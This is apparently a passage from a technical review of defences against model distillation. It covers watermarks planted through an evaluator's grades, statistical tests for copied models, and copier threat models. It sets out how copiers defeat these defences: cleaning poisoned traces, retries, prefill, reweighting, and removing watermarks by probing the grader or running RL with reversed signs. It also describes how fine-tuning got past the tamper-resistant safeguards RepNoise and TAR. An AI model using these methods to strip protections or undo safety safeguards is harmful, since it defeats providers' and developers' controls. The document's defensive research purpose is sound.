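### A mark in the grades

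Text watermarks don't work if the copier never trains on the teacher's text. The student can instead write its own answers and train on the teacher's grades. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. *Radioactive Feedback* puts the watermark in the grades, so it enters the student during RL, unlike the marks above.

The provider starts from features on which equally good answers can differ. Some are surface habits, such as using single or double quotation marks in code, or ending a solution with "So" or "Therefore". Others are strategies, such as solving a geometry problem with or without coordinates. Similarly, a programmer can either walk through a network or merge sets of connected points to check whether two points are connected. For each feature $j$, the provider records which alternative it prefers as a secret sign $c_j$ (+1 or −1), and the list of these signs is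 the code.

Each question tests one feature. Let $\phi$ be +1 or −1 according to which alternative an answer uses, and 0 if that is unclear. The evaluator, itself a language model, first forms an ordinary score $r_0$ between 0 and $R$, and then returns

$$r=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,R]}\big(r_0+\rho R\,e\,c_j\,\phi\big),$$

where $e$ is 1 if the ordinary score is high enough and the alternative is clear, and 0 otherwise. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and $R$. Li and colleagues used $R=100$, $\rho=0.05$ and a minimum score of 60. A good solution worth 80 therefore gets 85 if it uses the preferred alternative and 75 if it uses the other, while a poor one worth 30 gets 30 either way. The adjustment can reverse the order of two answers only if their ordinary scores are within 10 points of each other. No program enforces any of this. The provider writes the rule into the evaluator's instructions,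 and the evaluator applies it as well as it can.

An adjustment of five points out of 100 can have a large effect because GRPO standardises the scores for each question. If 16 answers are all worth 80 and half use each alternative, the adjusted scores are 85 and 75. The standard deviation is 5, so the preferred answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, and the hidden preference is the only thing the student learns from that question. If the ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 20, the adjustment shifts the advantages by only about 0.25. The mark should therefore grow fastest on questions where the student's answers are about equally good, which is also where it does the least harm.

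The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 programming and mathematics questions, with GPT-6 Astra as the evaluator and four strategy features. Among correct answers that clearly used one alternative, the effect is the share using the preferred alternative minus the same share for a student trained with ordinary scores. On problems from other collections, the effect was 19.1 percentage points for programming and 11.6 for mathematics, or 15.35 on average. The mark did not lower the student's accuracy. With $\rho$ at 0.01, the effect was 4.2 points. Doubling $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.10 added less than 2 points and slightly lowered accuracy.

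### Testing a suspect for the code

The provider asks the suspect $n$ questions and computes

$$T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,c_{j(i)}\,\phi_i,$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and $j(i)$ is the feature that question $i$ tests. Suppose that 800 of 2,000 answers are correct and clearly use one alternative, 475 of them the preferred one and 325 the other. Then $T=(475-325)/2000=0.075$.

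Models have natural preferences, so a positive $T$ proves nothing by itself. The provider therefore computes $T$ for $M$ reference models that never received the marked scores. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{reference models with } T \text{ at least as high as the suspect's}\}}{1+M}.$$

Li and colleagues trained 100 reference models for each of two students, the Qwen model and Llama-3-8B. Half had ordinary scores and half had scores marked with unrelated features. The highest reference values of $T$ were 0.015 for Qwen and 0.0115 for Llama, while all eight marked students scored between 0.066 and 0.083. None of 40 models from other families exceeded the limits.

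The separation is wide, but the test has weaknesses that a text watermark doesn't have. With 100 reference models, $p$ can never be lower than 1/101, however strong the mark. The reference models started from the same base model as the suspect and trained on the same questions. A real provider may know neither, and would have to guess both before training 100 models. Four signs allow only 16 codes, and the codes of different owners must differ in at least two places, so the scheme supports at most eight owners.

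### The graded students after more training

Li and colleagues then trained marked and unmarked students in parallel for another 1,024 steps. Some had supervised fine-tuning on general conversations, and others had more RL with an evaluator that used ordinary scores. The table gives the effect in percentage points.

| Mark | Student | At the start | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
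| "So" or "Therefore", GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 43.6 | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| "So" or "Therefore", SVAMP | Llama-3-8B | 64.9 | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Four solution strategies | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.35 | 15.17 | 18.71 |

SVAMP is another set of school word problems. Fine-tuning removed about a tenth of the surface habit and about a hundredth of the strategy preference. RL removed almost nothing, and the strategy preference grew by more than 3 points after a switch to a different evaluator. This is the most direct evidence so far that a mark can survive further training of a language model. The 1,024 steps make it a serious test, since marking the Qwen student took only about 200.

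The group suggests that strategies are harder to overwrite than conventions. That is plausible, but the two cases compared also differ in model and subject. The fine-tuning data also matters. General conversations contain many sentences that begin with "So" but few solutions to geometry problems, so they provided little training signal to change the student's strategies. Fine-tuning on another teacher's programming and mathematics solutions would be a harder test, and a copier would be likely to do this.

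The RL result has a similar weakness. GRPO penalised drift from a reference model, which was the marked student itself, so the penalty helped preserve the mark. A copier who dropped the penalty, or used the original unmarked model as the reference, might remove more of the mark.

The group also measured only the size of the effect in these students, without running the detection test. An effect of 15 points would very probably still pass it. But the reference models had no further training, so a fair test would need to train them further too.

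Deliberate removal worked much better. Fine-tuning the marked Qwen student for 2,048 steps on a balanced mixture of questions covering all four features reduced the effect from 15.35 points to 7.2. In a separate attempt, RL with the signs of the code reversed reduced it to 1.8. If $T$ shrinks in proportion to the effect, the first student would have a $T$ of about 0.03, twice the limit, and the second would fall below the limit.

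The stronger attack is unrealistic in that it uses the secret code. A copier would first have to discover which features the provider was rewarding and in which direction. That may not be hard for someone who can submit pairs of answers that differ in one feature and compare the scores, although the provider could limit this by monitoring for such probing. The balanced mixture can be built without knowing the directions, but it must still cover the right features.

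It is less clear how much accuracy the copy loses when the mark is removed. *Radioactive Feedback* plots the students' accuracy during removal alongside that of unmarked students given the same number of ordinary training steps, but it does not report the numbers. If the loss is small, a copier who has worked out the code has no reason to keep the mark.

### Why a mark can outlast a performance gap

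RL with checkable answers discourages the mistakes that a defence has taught a student, but a mark can survive if it doesn't affect whether answers are correct. If a student ends 70% of its solutions with "Therefore" and 30% with "So", and both kinds are right equally often, neither earns a higher average reward, so RL doesn't systematically change the proportions. Chance may still shift them, and RL's tendency to concentrate on the approaches a model already uses most often could explain why the strategy preference grew.

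This works only if the marked habit is as good as the alternative. Li and colleagues started with 32 possible features of Python code, and the difficulty was finding pairs of alternatives that both arise naturally and work about equally well. If a mark made answers slightly worse, RL would start to remove it. The Python habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often led to correct answers, survived RL.

A mark is also easier to measure than a performance gap. An accuracy gap of 1 point on a 500-problem test could easily be due to chance, but an excess of 1 point in the probability of green tokens is unmistakable after 200,000 contexts, and a single long answer can supply hundreds of contexts. A mark can therefore lose most of its strength and still be detectable, whereas a performance gap that shrinks as much no longer protects anything.

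An inherited text watermark should last longer under RL than under supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unmarked text pulls the student back towards ordinary word choices. In RL, the student learns from its own writing, which already contains the mark. Nobody has tested this on students distilled from watermarked text, although a test would need only the checkpoints from an ordinary retest and the watermark key.

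### What an owner can do with a surviving mark

Even a watermark that survives further training perfectly doesn't make the student less useful to the copier. It can only help the owner prove the copying after the copier already has the model, and that proof matters if it leads to consequences such as a ban, a lawsuit over broken terms of service or pressure from a government.

An inherited watermark also shows only that a model trained on marked text, not how the text got there. Sander and colleagues point out that people paid to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT to do it. A company could also pick up marked text from public datasets. Showing that the text came from a large distillation campaign would require other evidence, such as account records.

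Gu and colleagues showed that a model trained on watermarked text can produce new text with the same watermark, so someone could use such a model to make harmful writing seem to come from the original provider. They concluded that a watermark should not be used to blame a particular model for a text. A developer who unknowingly trained on text from such an imitator could also end up with a model that looks like a copy of the original.

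False alarms matter more as providers test more models. At the 1% level that *Radioactive Feedback* uses, a provider that checked 200 models not distilled from its own would expect to flag about two. A strong text watermark gives p-values small enough to remain significant after correcting for that many tests, but a faded one may not.

A provider can test for its mark only in models it can access. Testing is easy if the copier publishes the weights, and still possible if the copier sells access, because the provider can query the model. The mark gives no protection against a company or government that uses its copy in private, because the provider cannot test that copy.

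## Building a realistic threat model for testing a defence

Every test of a defence assumes something about the copier. When Javaheri and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling, their copier ran RL but trained on the poisoned traces exactly as they arrived, including stray words. Two other groups tested the same defence against copiers that cleaned the traces, repeated requests or favoured the better examples, but never ran RL. A real copier could combine RL with all of these steps, and nobody has yet tested a defence against one who does.

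### Requests, questions and the interface

Libon and colleagues describe a copier by a triple $(Q,D,P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the number of requests the copier can send to the teacher, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different questions it has available. The interface profile $P$ covers what the provider lets a customer send, what it does to an answer before releasing it, and what it returns. A provider changes $P$ when it replaces reasoning with summaries and lowers $Q$ when it bans accounts.

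Most earlier tests sent each question once, which makes $Q$ equal to $D$. A threat model should set the two separately because writing good questions takes work, whereas sending extra requests costs money and raises the risk of detection. A copier that can send more requests than it has questions can repeat a question when the answer is wrong.

This framework sets no limit on what the copier does on its own computers, including filtering, rewriting and training, because the provider can control access to the teacher but not the copier's hardware.

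### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues applied the framework to antidistillation sampling. They kept the original experiment's models and training settings, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student and 5,231 GSM8K questions. They focused on defence strengths at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. At the highest of these strengths, teacher accuracy fell by 20% and student accuracy by about 40%, which left the student worse than the undistilled model.

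The first improvement to the attack was a short clean-up program. Antidistillation sampling often makes the teacher repeat nonsense until it reaches the length limit. The program shortens runs of identical characters, deletes repeated lines and collapses repeated phrases of up to six tokens. It needs no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence. It recovered much of the lost accuracy and made the student more accurate than the undistilled model at every defence strength in the range.

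Adding a second step worked better still. GPT-4o mini picked out the tokens that looked like noise, and the copier deleted them. The model could only choose tokens to delete, so it could not add mathematics of its own. After both steps, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did.

Discarding traces with wrong answers, by contrast, barely helped. So most of the damage that appears before RL probably comes from the rest of the text, not from wrong final answers. If stray text also caused the gap that widened under RL in Javaheri and colleagues' Llama students, a few lines of code might remove that gap too. The best evidence that this defence lasts would then apply only to copiers who don't clean their data.

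When the copier could make only one request per question on average, retrying after a wrong answer made little difference, because each retry left another question unasked. A larger query budget removed that trade-off. At the three weakest of the five defence strengths tested, a copier with at least $2D$ requests recovered almost fully. Full recovery meant matching a student whose teacher had lost the same accuracy through a higher sampling temperature, which hardly harms students in this range.

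Allowing prefill removed most of the remaining damage. This feature, which some APIs offer, lets the customer write the beginning of the teacher's answer. The group made every answer begin with the word "First", which added about 5 points to the student's accuracy. With prefill and the larger query budgets, the student nearly recovered at every strength in the range.

A single word can matter this much because the defence has most influence where the teacher's likeliest tokens have similar probabilities. If the top two have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.29, and a small adjustment can reverse their order. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, the difference is 3.9, so reversing the order takes a much larger adjustment. Fixing the first word makes the teacher's later tokens more predictable, so the defence changes fewer of them.

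DeepSeek's API offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence could therefore protect one company's model much better than another's.

### The retries an honest customer would need

A tester still has to choose a value for $Q$. Libon and colleagues suggest the matched-utility budget, which gives the copier as many requests per question as an honest customer would need to get a right answer. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest customers to retry, and a provider that allows those retries can't reasonably assume that a copier has none.

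If the teacher solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each try, the expected number of tries is $1/p_i$, and the budget is

$$Q=D\times\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac1{p_i}.$$

Suppose the defended teacher is right 70% of the time. If every question were equally hard, a customer would need $1/0.7=1.43$ tries on average, and the copier would get about 7,500 requests for 5,231 questions. Now suppose instead that the teacher solves 80% of the questions with probability 0.85 and the rest with probability 0.10. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the average number of tries is

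$$0.8\times\frac1{0.85}+0.2\times\frac1{0.10}=2.94,$$

so the budget rises to about 15,400. A few hard questions account for most of the requests.

Libon and colleagues stopped after 16 tries and averaged only over the questions solved by then, so their estimate of tries per question is too low. In the second example, that method would give about 2.1 instead of 2.9. Even with the lower estimate, the copier almost fully recovered at the stronger settings, where honest customers also need the most retries.

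The budget is generous to the copier in one respect. Customers often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so many would never retry. A copier that plans to run RL can spot wrong answers because it already has the right ones. But 15,000 requests from one buyer might attract attention that a few retries by each of many customers would not.

### A student that favours the useful examples

In *The Distillation Game*, Youssef Allouah and colleagues gave the copier no extra requests at all. It could only decide how much weight to give each trace it already had. They describe the contest as a game in which the provider moves first. Let $p_T$ be the ordinary teacher, $\tilde p$ the defended one, and $w$ the distribution of text that the student in effect trains on after reweighting. If $v(x)$ is the value of text $x$ for training, the game, averaged over questions, is

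$$\min_{\tilde p:\,D(\tilde p\|p_T)\le\varepsilon}\;\;\max_{w:\,D(w\|\tilde p)\le\rho}\;\;\sum_x w(x)\,v(x).$$

The provider tries to minimise the value of what the copier obtains, while the copier tries to maximise it. The budget $\varepsilon$ keeps the defended teacher close to the ordinary one, so it stays useful to customers. The budget $\rho$ limits how selective the copier can be. Setting $\rho=0$ gives the usual test, in which the student treats all traces alike.

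For a given defended teacher, the copier's best choice is

$$w(x)\propto\tilde p(x)\,e^{\eta v(x)},$$

where a larger $\eta$ means stronger selection. To estimate $v$, the copier checks whether a training step on a trace would also lower the student's loss on held-out solutions. Suppose three traces in a batch have values of 4, 2 and −4, and $\eta$ is 0.5, as in the experiments. They get weights of 72%, 27% and 1%, so a trace full of repeated nonsense hardly affects the student.

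The group used the same teacher and student models as the original antidistillation sampling experiments and averaged three runs. The figures are accuracies in per cent. Time is how long the text took to generate, relative to an undefended teacher.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, adaptive weights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 1.00 |
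| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 2.93 |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 1.64 |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.00 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85 |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33 |

Reweighting raised the accuracy of students trained on antidistillation sampling's text by about 50% in relative terms, which is 17 points on GSM8K and 4.5 on MATH. It did not help students trained on ordinary text, so the gain came from undoing the defence. With reweighting, the defence lowered the student's accuracy on GSM8K by 5 points, the same amount it lowered the teacher's.

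Simple filters did much worse. In a separate experiment, the group discarded every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or more than eight repeats of a token in a row. Under antidistillation sampling, this raised the student's score by only 2.6 points, and the adaptive student, trained on all the traces, finished almost 16 points higher. Libon and colleagues' clean-up probably worked better than this filter because it removed the nonsense and kept the solution around it.

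The adaptive student needs good held-out solutions. The copier can easily get these for school mathematics, but getting them may be the main difficulty for a skill that only the teacher has.

### Mixing the teacher with a weaker model

The same mathematics gives the provider a rule. For a fixed student, the best defended teacher is

$$\tilde p(x)\propto p_T(x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x)},$$

which makes valuable text less likely. With the gradient-based estimate of $v$, this becomes the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates. The group proposed a cheaper estimate, $v(x)=\log p_T(x)-\log p_S(x)$, where $p_S$ is a stand-in student. Text that the teacher finds much likelier than the stand-in does probably reflects something the stand-in can't yet do. Substituting this into the rule, and writing $\gamma$ for the strength, gives the Product-of-Experts defence:

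$$\tilde p(x)\propto p_T(x)^{1-\gamma}\,p_S(x)^{\gamma}.$$

The provider applies the formula to one token at a time. In the soda problem, the teacher gives the right number a probability of 0.80, an unfinished but correct expression 0.15 and a wrong number 0.05. If the stand-in gives them 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and $\gamma$ is 0.65, the defended teacher gives them 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. The odds between any two tokens lie between the teacher's odds and the stand-in's. A token that is very unlikely under both models therefore stays unlikely, which is why this defence produces less nonsense than antidistillation sampling.

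Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how easily a reader could check the reasoning in each trace, and gave more high scores to traces from Product-of-Experts than to those from antidistillation sampling. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30 traces. The two defences protected the teacher about equally against the adaptive student on both tests, given the variation between runs. Product-of-Experts costs less and produces more readable traces.

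The provider's rule assumes a fixed student, so it is not the best defence against a student that reweights the traces it trains on. An adaptive copier concentrates on the few most valuable traces, and a defence designed for it would have to suppress those in particular.

Reading the released text can also change how one interprets an accuracy score. *The Distillation Game* examined the public training data from Ma and colleagues' trace-rewriting defence. The median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, and nearly 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. That explains why students trained on these traces did little better than students trained on answers alone. A provider could achieve much the same result by withholding the reasoning.

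### Where further training fits in

Neither group trained its students further after distillation. Libon and colleagues' framework clearly permits this, since it treats all training of the student as free. They also argue that a defence can be called robust only if it has been tested against a copier who uses everything the threat model allows. By that standard their own test is incomplete, and a defence that passed it could still fail if the copier went on to train the student with RL.

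The distillation game excludes RL by definition, because its copier can only reweight text that the teacher released, whereas in RL the student trains on text it writes itself. The definition of $v$ could still accommodate RL if $v$ measured how much a trace improves the student's score after RL, but estimating that would take a lot of compute. The gradient method estimates the effect of only one training step, and Kang and colleagues found that the data that gives the best score before RL doesn't always give the best score after it.

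RL may help the copier more under some defences than others. If cleaning and RL repair the same damage, doing both would help little more than doing one. But cleaning might restore occasional correct solutions that RL can then make reliable, in which case the combination would help far more than either alone. Measuring pass@64 on cleaned and uncleaned students before RL would give an early indication of which is happening.

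### The runs a test needs

A trustworthy test compares several students that start from the same model and receive the same RL.

| Text used before RL | What the final score measures |
|---|---|
| None | What the copier can reach without the teacher |
| Undefended traces | What the copier gains if there is no defence |
| Defended traces, used as received | What a careless copier gains |
| Defended traces, after cleaning, retries and reweighting | What an adaptive copier gains |
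| Traces from an equally inaccurate teacher with no defence | Whether the defence does more than make the teacher worse |

The first three are essential for any defence that aims to weaken the student. All of them need the same questions, prompts and scoring. The copier with undefended traces should get the same number of requests as the one with defended traces, or gains from extra data could be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

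A tester should start with the first two runs and switch to a different model or test if undefended traces barely raise the final score. Most small Qwen models would fail this check, but Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2B would pass and would cover two other model families.

RL alone may be too weak a baseline for judging a commercial model, because a copier can also collect traces from a free model. Libon and colleagues recommend setting budgets according to the copier's next-best option. In the summary experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces, defended or not, gave the copier no advantage over those from the free Qwen teacher. A provider should therefore also compare against a student trained on the best freely available teacher, and test its defence on tasks where its own model outperforms that teacher.

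### Why one run is not enough

Research on a related problem shows that a single run can easily mislead. Developers who publish a model's weights want its safeguards to survive fine-tuning by others. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-examines two methods that seemed to achieve this. RepNoise makes a model's internal representation of harmful material resemble random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), removes dangerous knowledge and then trains the model to resist having it restored.

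The original RepNoise test always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues ran the attack five times with the same code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples. At two of the learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard. Rerunning TAR's tests with different random seeds exposed the same weakness. Small changes to the training program, its settings or the prompt could also defeat the defences.

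*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that a single run can rank two safeguards wrongly. It compared RepNoise with BECON, using a score on which lower means less harmful. RepNoise did better in the first run, scoring 15.7 to BECON's 27.5. It did worse in the next two, scoring 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times.

Distillation tests differ in that the defender never controls the student's weights, and success is a matter of degree. They also add randomness from sampling the teacher's traces and from the student's own attempts during RL, so each repeat should cover the whole process, not just the final stage.

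The number of repeats needed depends on how much the scores vary. If final scores have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s=1.5$ points, five runs of each kind give a standard error of about 0.95 points, just enough to detect a gap of 2 points. Three kinds of student, two model families and five repeats make 30 RL runs. That is far more than the published retests used, but a well-funded laboratory should be able to afford it with students of 3 billion parameters.

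Average scores alone can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because a copier can train several students and keep the best. Suppose undefended students average 30% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and defended ones average 26% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average gap is 4 points, but the best of five students would typically score 31.2% without the defence and 29.5% with it, a gap of 1.7 points. Testers should report both gaps, and choose the best student using different problems from those used for the final score.

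### How much of the teacher's benefit survives

The three essential scores can be combined into one number. If $r$ is the score with RL only, $u$ the score with undefended traces and $d$ the score with defended ones, all measured after RL, the retained benefit is

$$B=\frac{d-r}{u-r}.$$

A value of 100% means the copier gained as much from the defended traces as it would have from undefended ones, and 0% means it gained nothing. A negative value means the defended traces did harm, but it counts the same as 0% when judging the defence, because the copier can skip the traces and use RL alone.

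The published studies don't report this ratio, so the values below are calculated from Javaheri and colleagues' results for the Llama student after one round. The defended text in those results was reasoning reconstructed from summaries. Gains are in points over RL alone.

| Test | Gain from full traces | Gain from reconstructed reasoning | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.0 | −4.0 | −50% |
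| Minerva | 6.3 | 5.2 | 83% |
| MATH500 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 135% |
| Average of the two harder tests | 5.45 | 5.7 | 105% |
| Average of all three | 6.2 | 2.4 | 39% |

Whether summaries count as a failed defence or a fairly good one depends on which tests are used, so a tester should choose them before seeing any results.

The ratio is also less precise than it looks. If the errors in the three scores are independent, with standard errors $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_d$, the standard error of $B$ is roughly

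$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+B^2\sigma_u^2+(1-B)^2\sigma_r^2}}{u-r}.$$

If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the standard error is 20 percentage points for the 39% figure and 27 for the 105% figure. Even on the harder tests, the true figure could be as low as about 50%.

When the undefended traces add almost nothing, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes meaningless as a measure of the defence. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, RL alone gave 40.3% and undefended traces gave 40.6%, so the teacher's whole benefit was 0.3 points. The student with mild poisoning scored 41.3%, a retained benefit of 333%. Calculating from the individual test scores instead of the rounded averages changes this to 300%. Using the undefended student from the group's earlier experiment, which reached 41.6%, changes it to 77%.

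A tester should therefore always publish the three scores, and add the ratio only when $u-r$ is several times its standard error. By that rule, the Llama results for antidistillation sampling are also doubtful, because the benefit was only 3.6 points and the baseline is uncertain.

### What the copier's computing costs

Treating RL as free is reasonable when the question is whether a provider can stop a determined company. But free RL would also help a copier who never uses the teacher. If RL alone would eventually reach the same score, the teacher's traces save the copier time and money. A comparison of final scores would miss that saving, because two Qwen students with the same score may have needed very different amounts of training.

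A tester can measure this saving by fixing a target score and finding the cheapest way to reach it. The main costs are requests and GPU-hours, since every route uses the same questions. The figures below are invented and use prices of 2 cents per request and 3 dollars per GPU-hour.

| Route to the target | Requests | GPU-hours | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Undefended traces, then RL | 8,000 | 200 | 760 |
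| Defended traces as received, then RL | 8,000 | 500 | 1,660 |
| Defended traces with retries and cleaning, then RL | 16,000 | 250 | 1,070 |

Without a defence, the teacher saves this copier $2,240. The defence reduces that saving by $900 (40%) for a careless copier, but by only $310 (14%) for a careful one, who spends $160 more on requests to save $750 on RL. A test that fixed either the request budget or the RL budget would not show this tradeoff.

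The cost that a defence imposes on a copier should include only the additional training the defence makes necessary. If a company runs RL on all its models, the RL it had already planned doesn't count. For some skills, RL alone might never reach the target, however much the copier spends, and a defence that kept those skills from the student would protect far more than this kind of calculation suggests.

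No test can cover every copier. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a defence to the attacks it was tested against, as safe ratings do. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A provider could state that a copier with 8,000 questions, 16,000 requests, the current API and 1,000 GPU-hours kept less than a quarter of the teacher's benefit on named tests. The provider would have to repeat the test whenever the API changed, as Libon and colleagues advise, and also when a better RL method or a stronger free teacher appeared.
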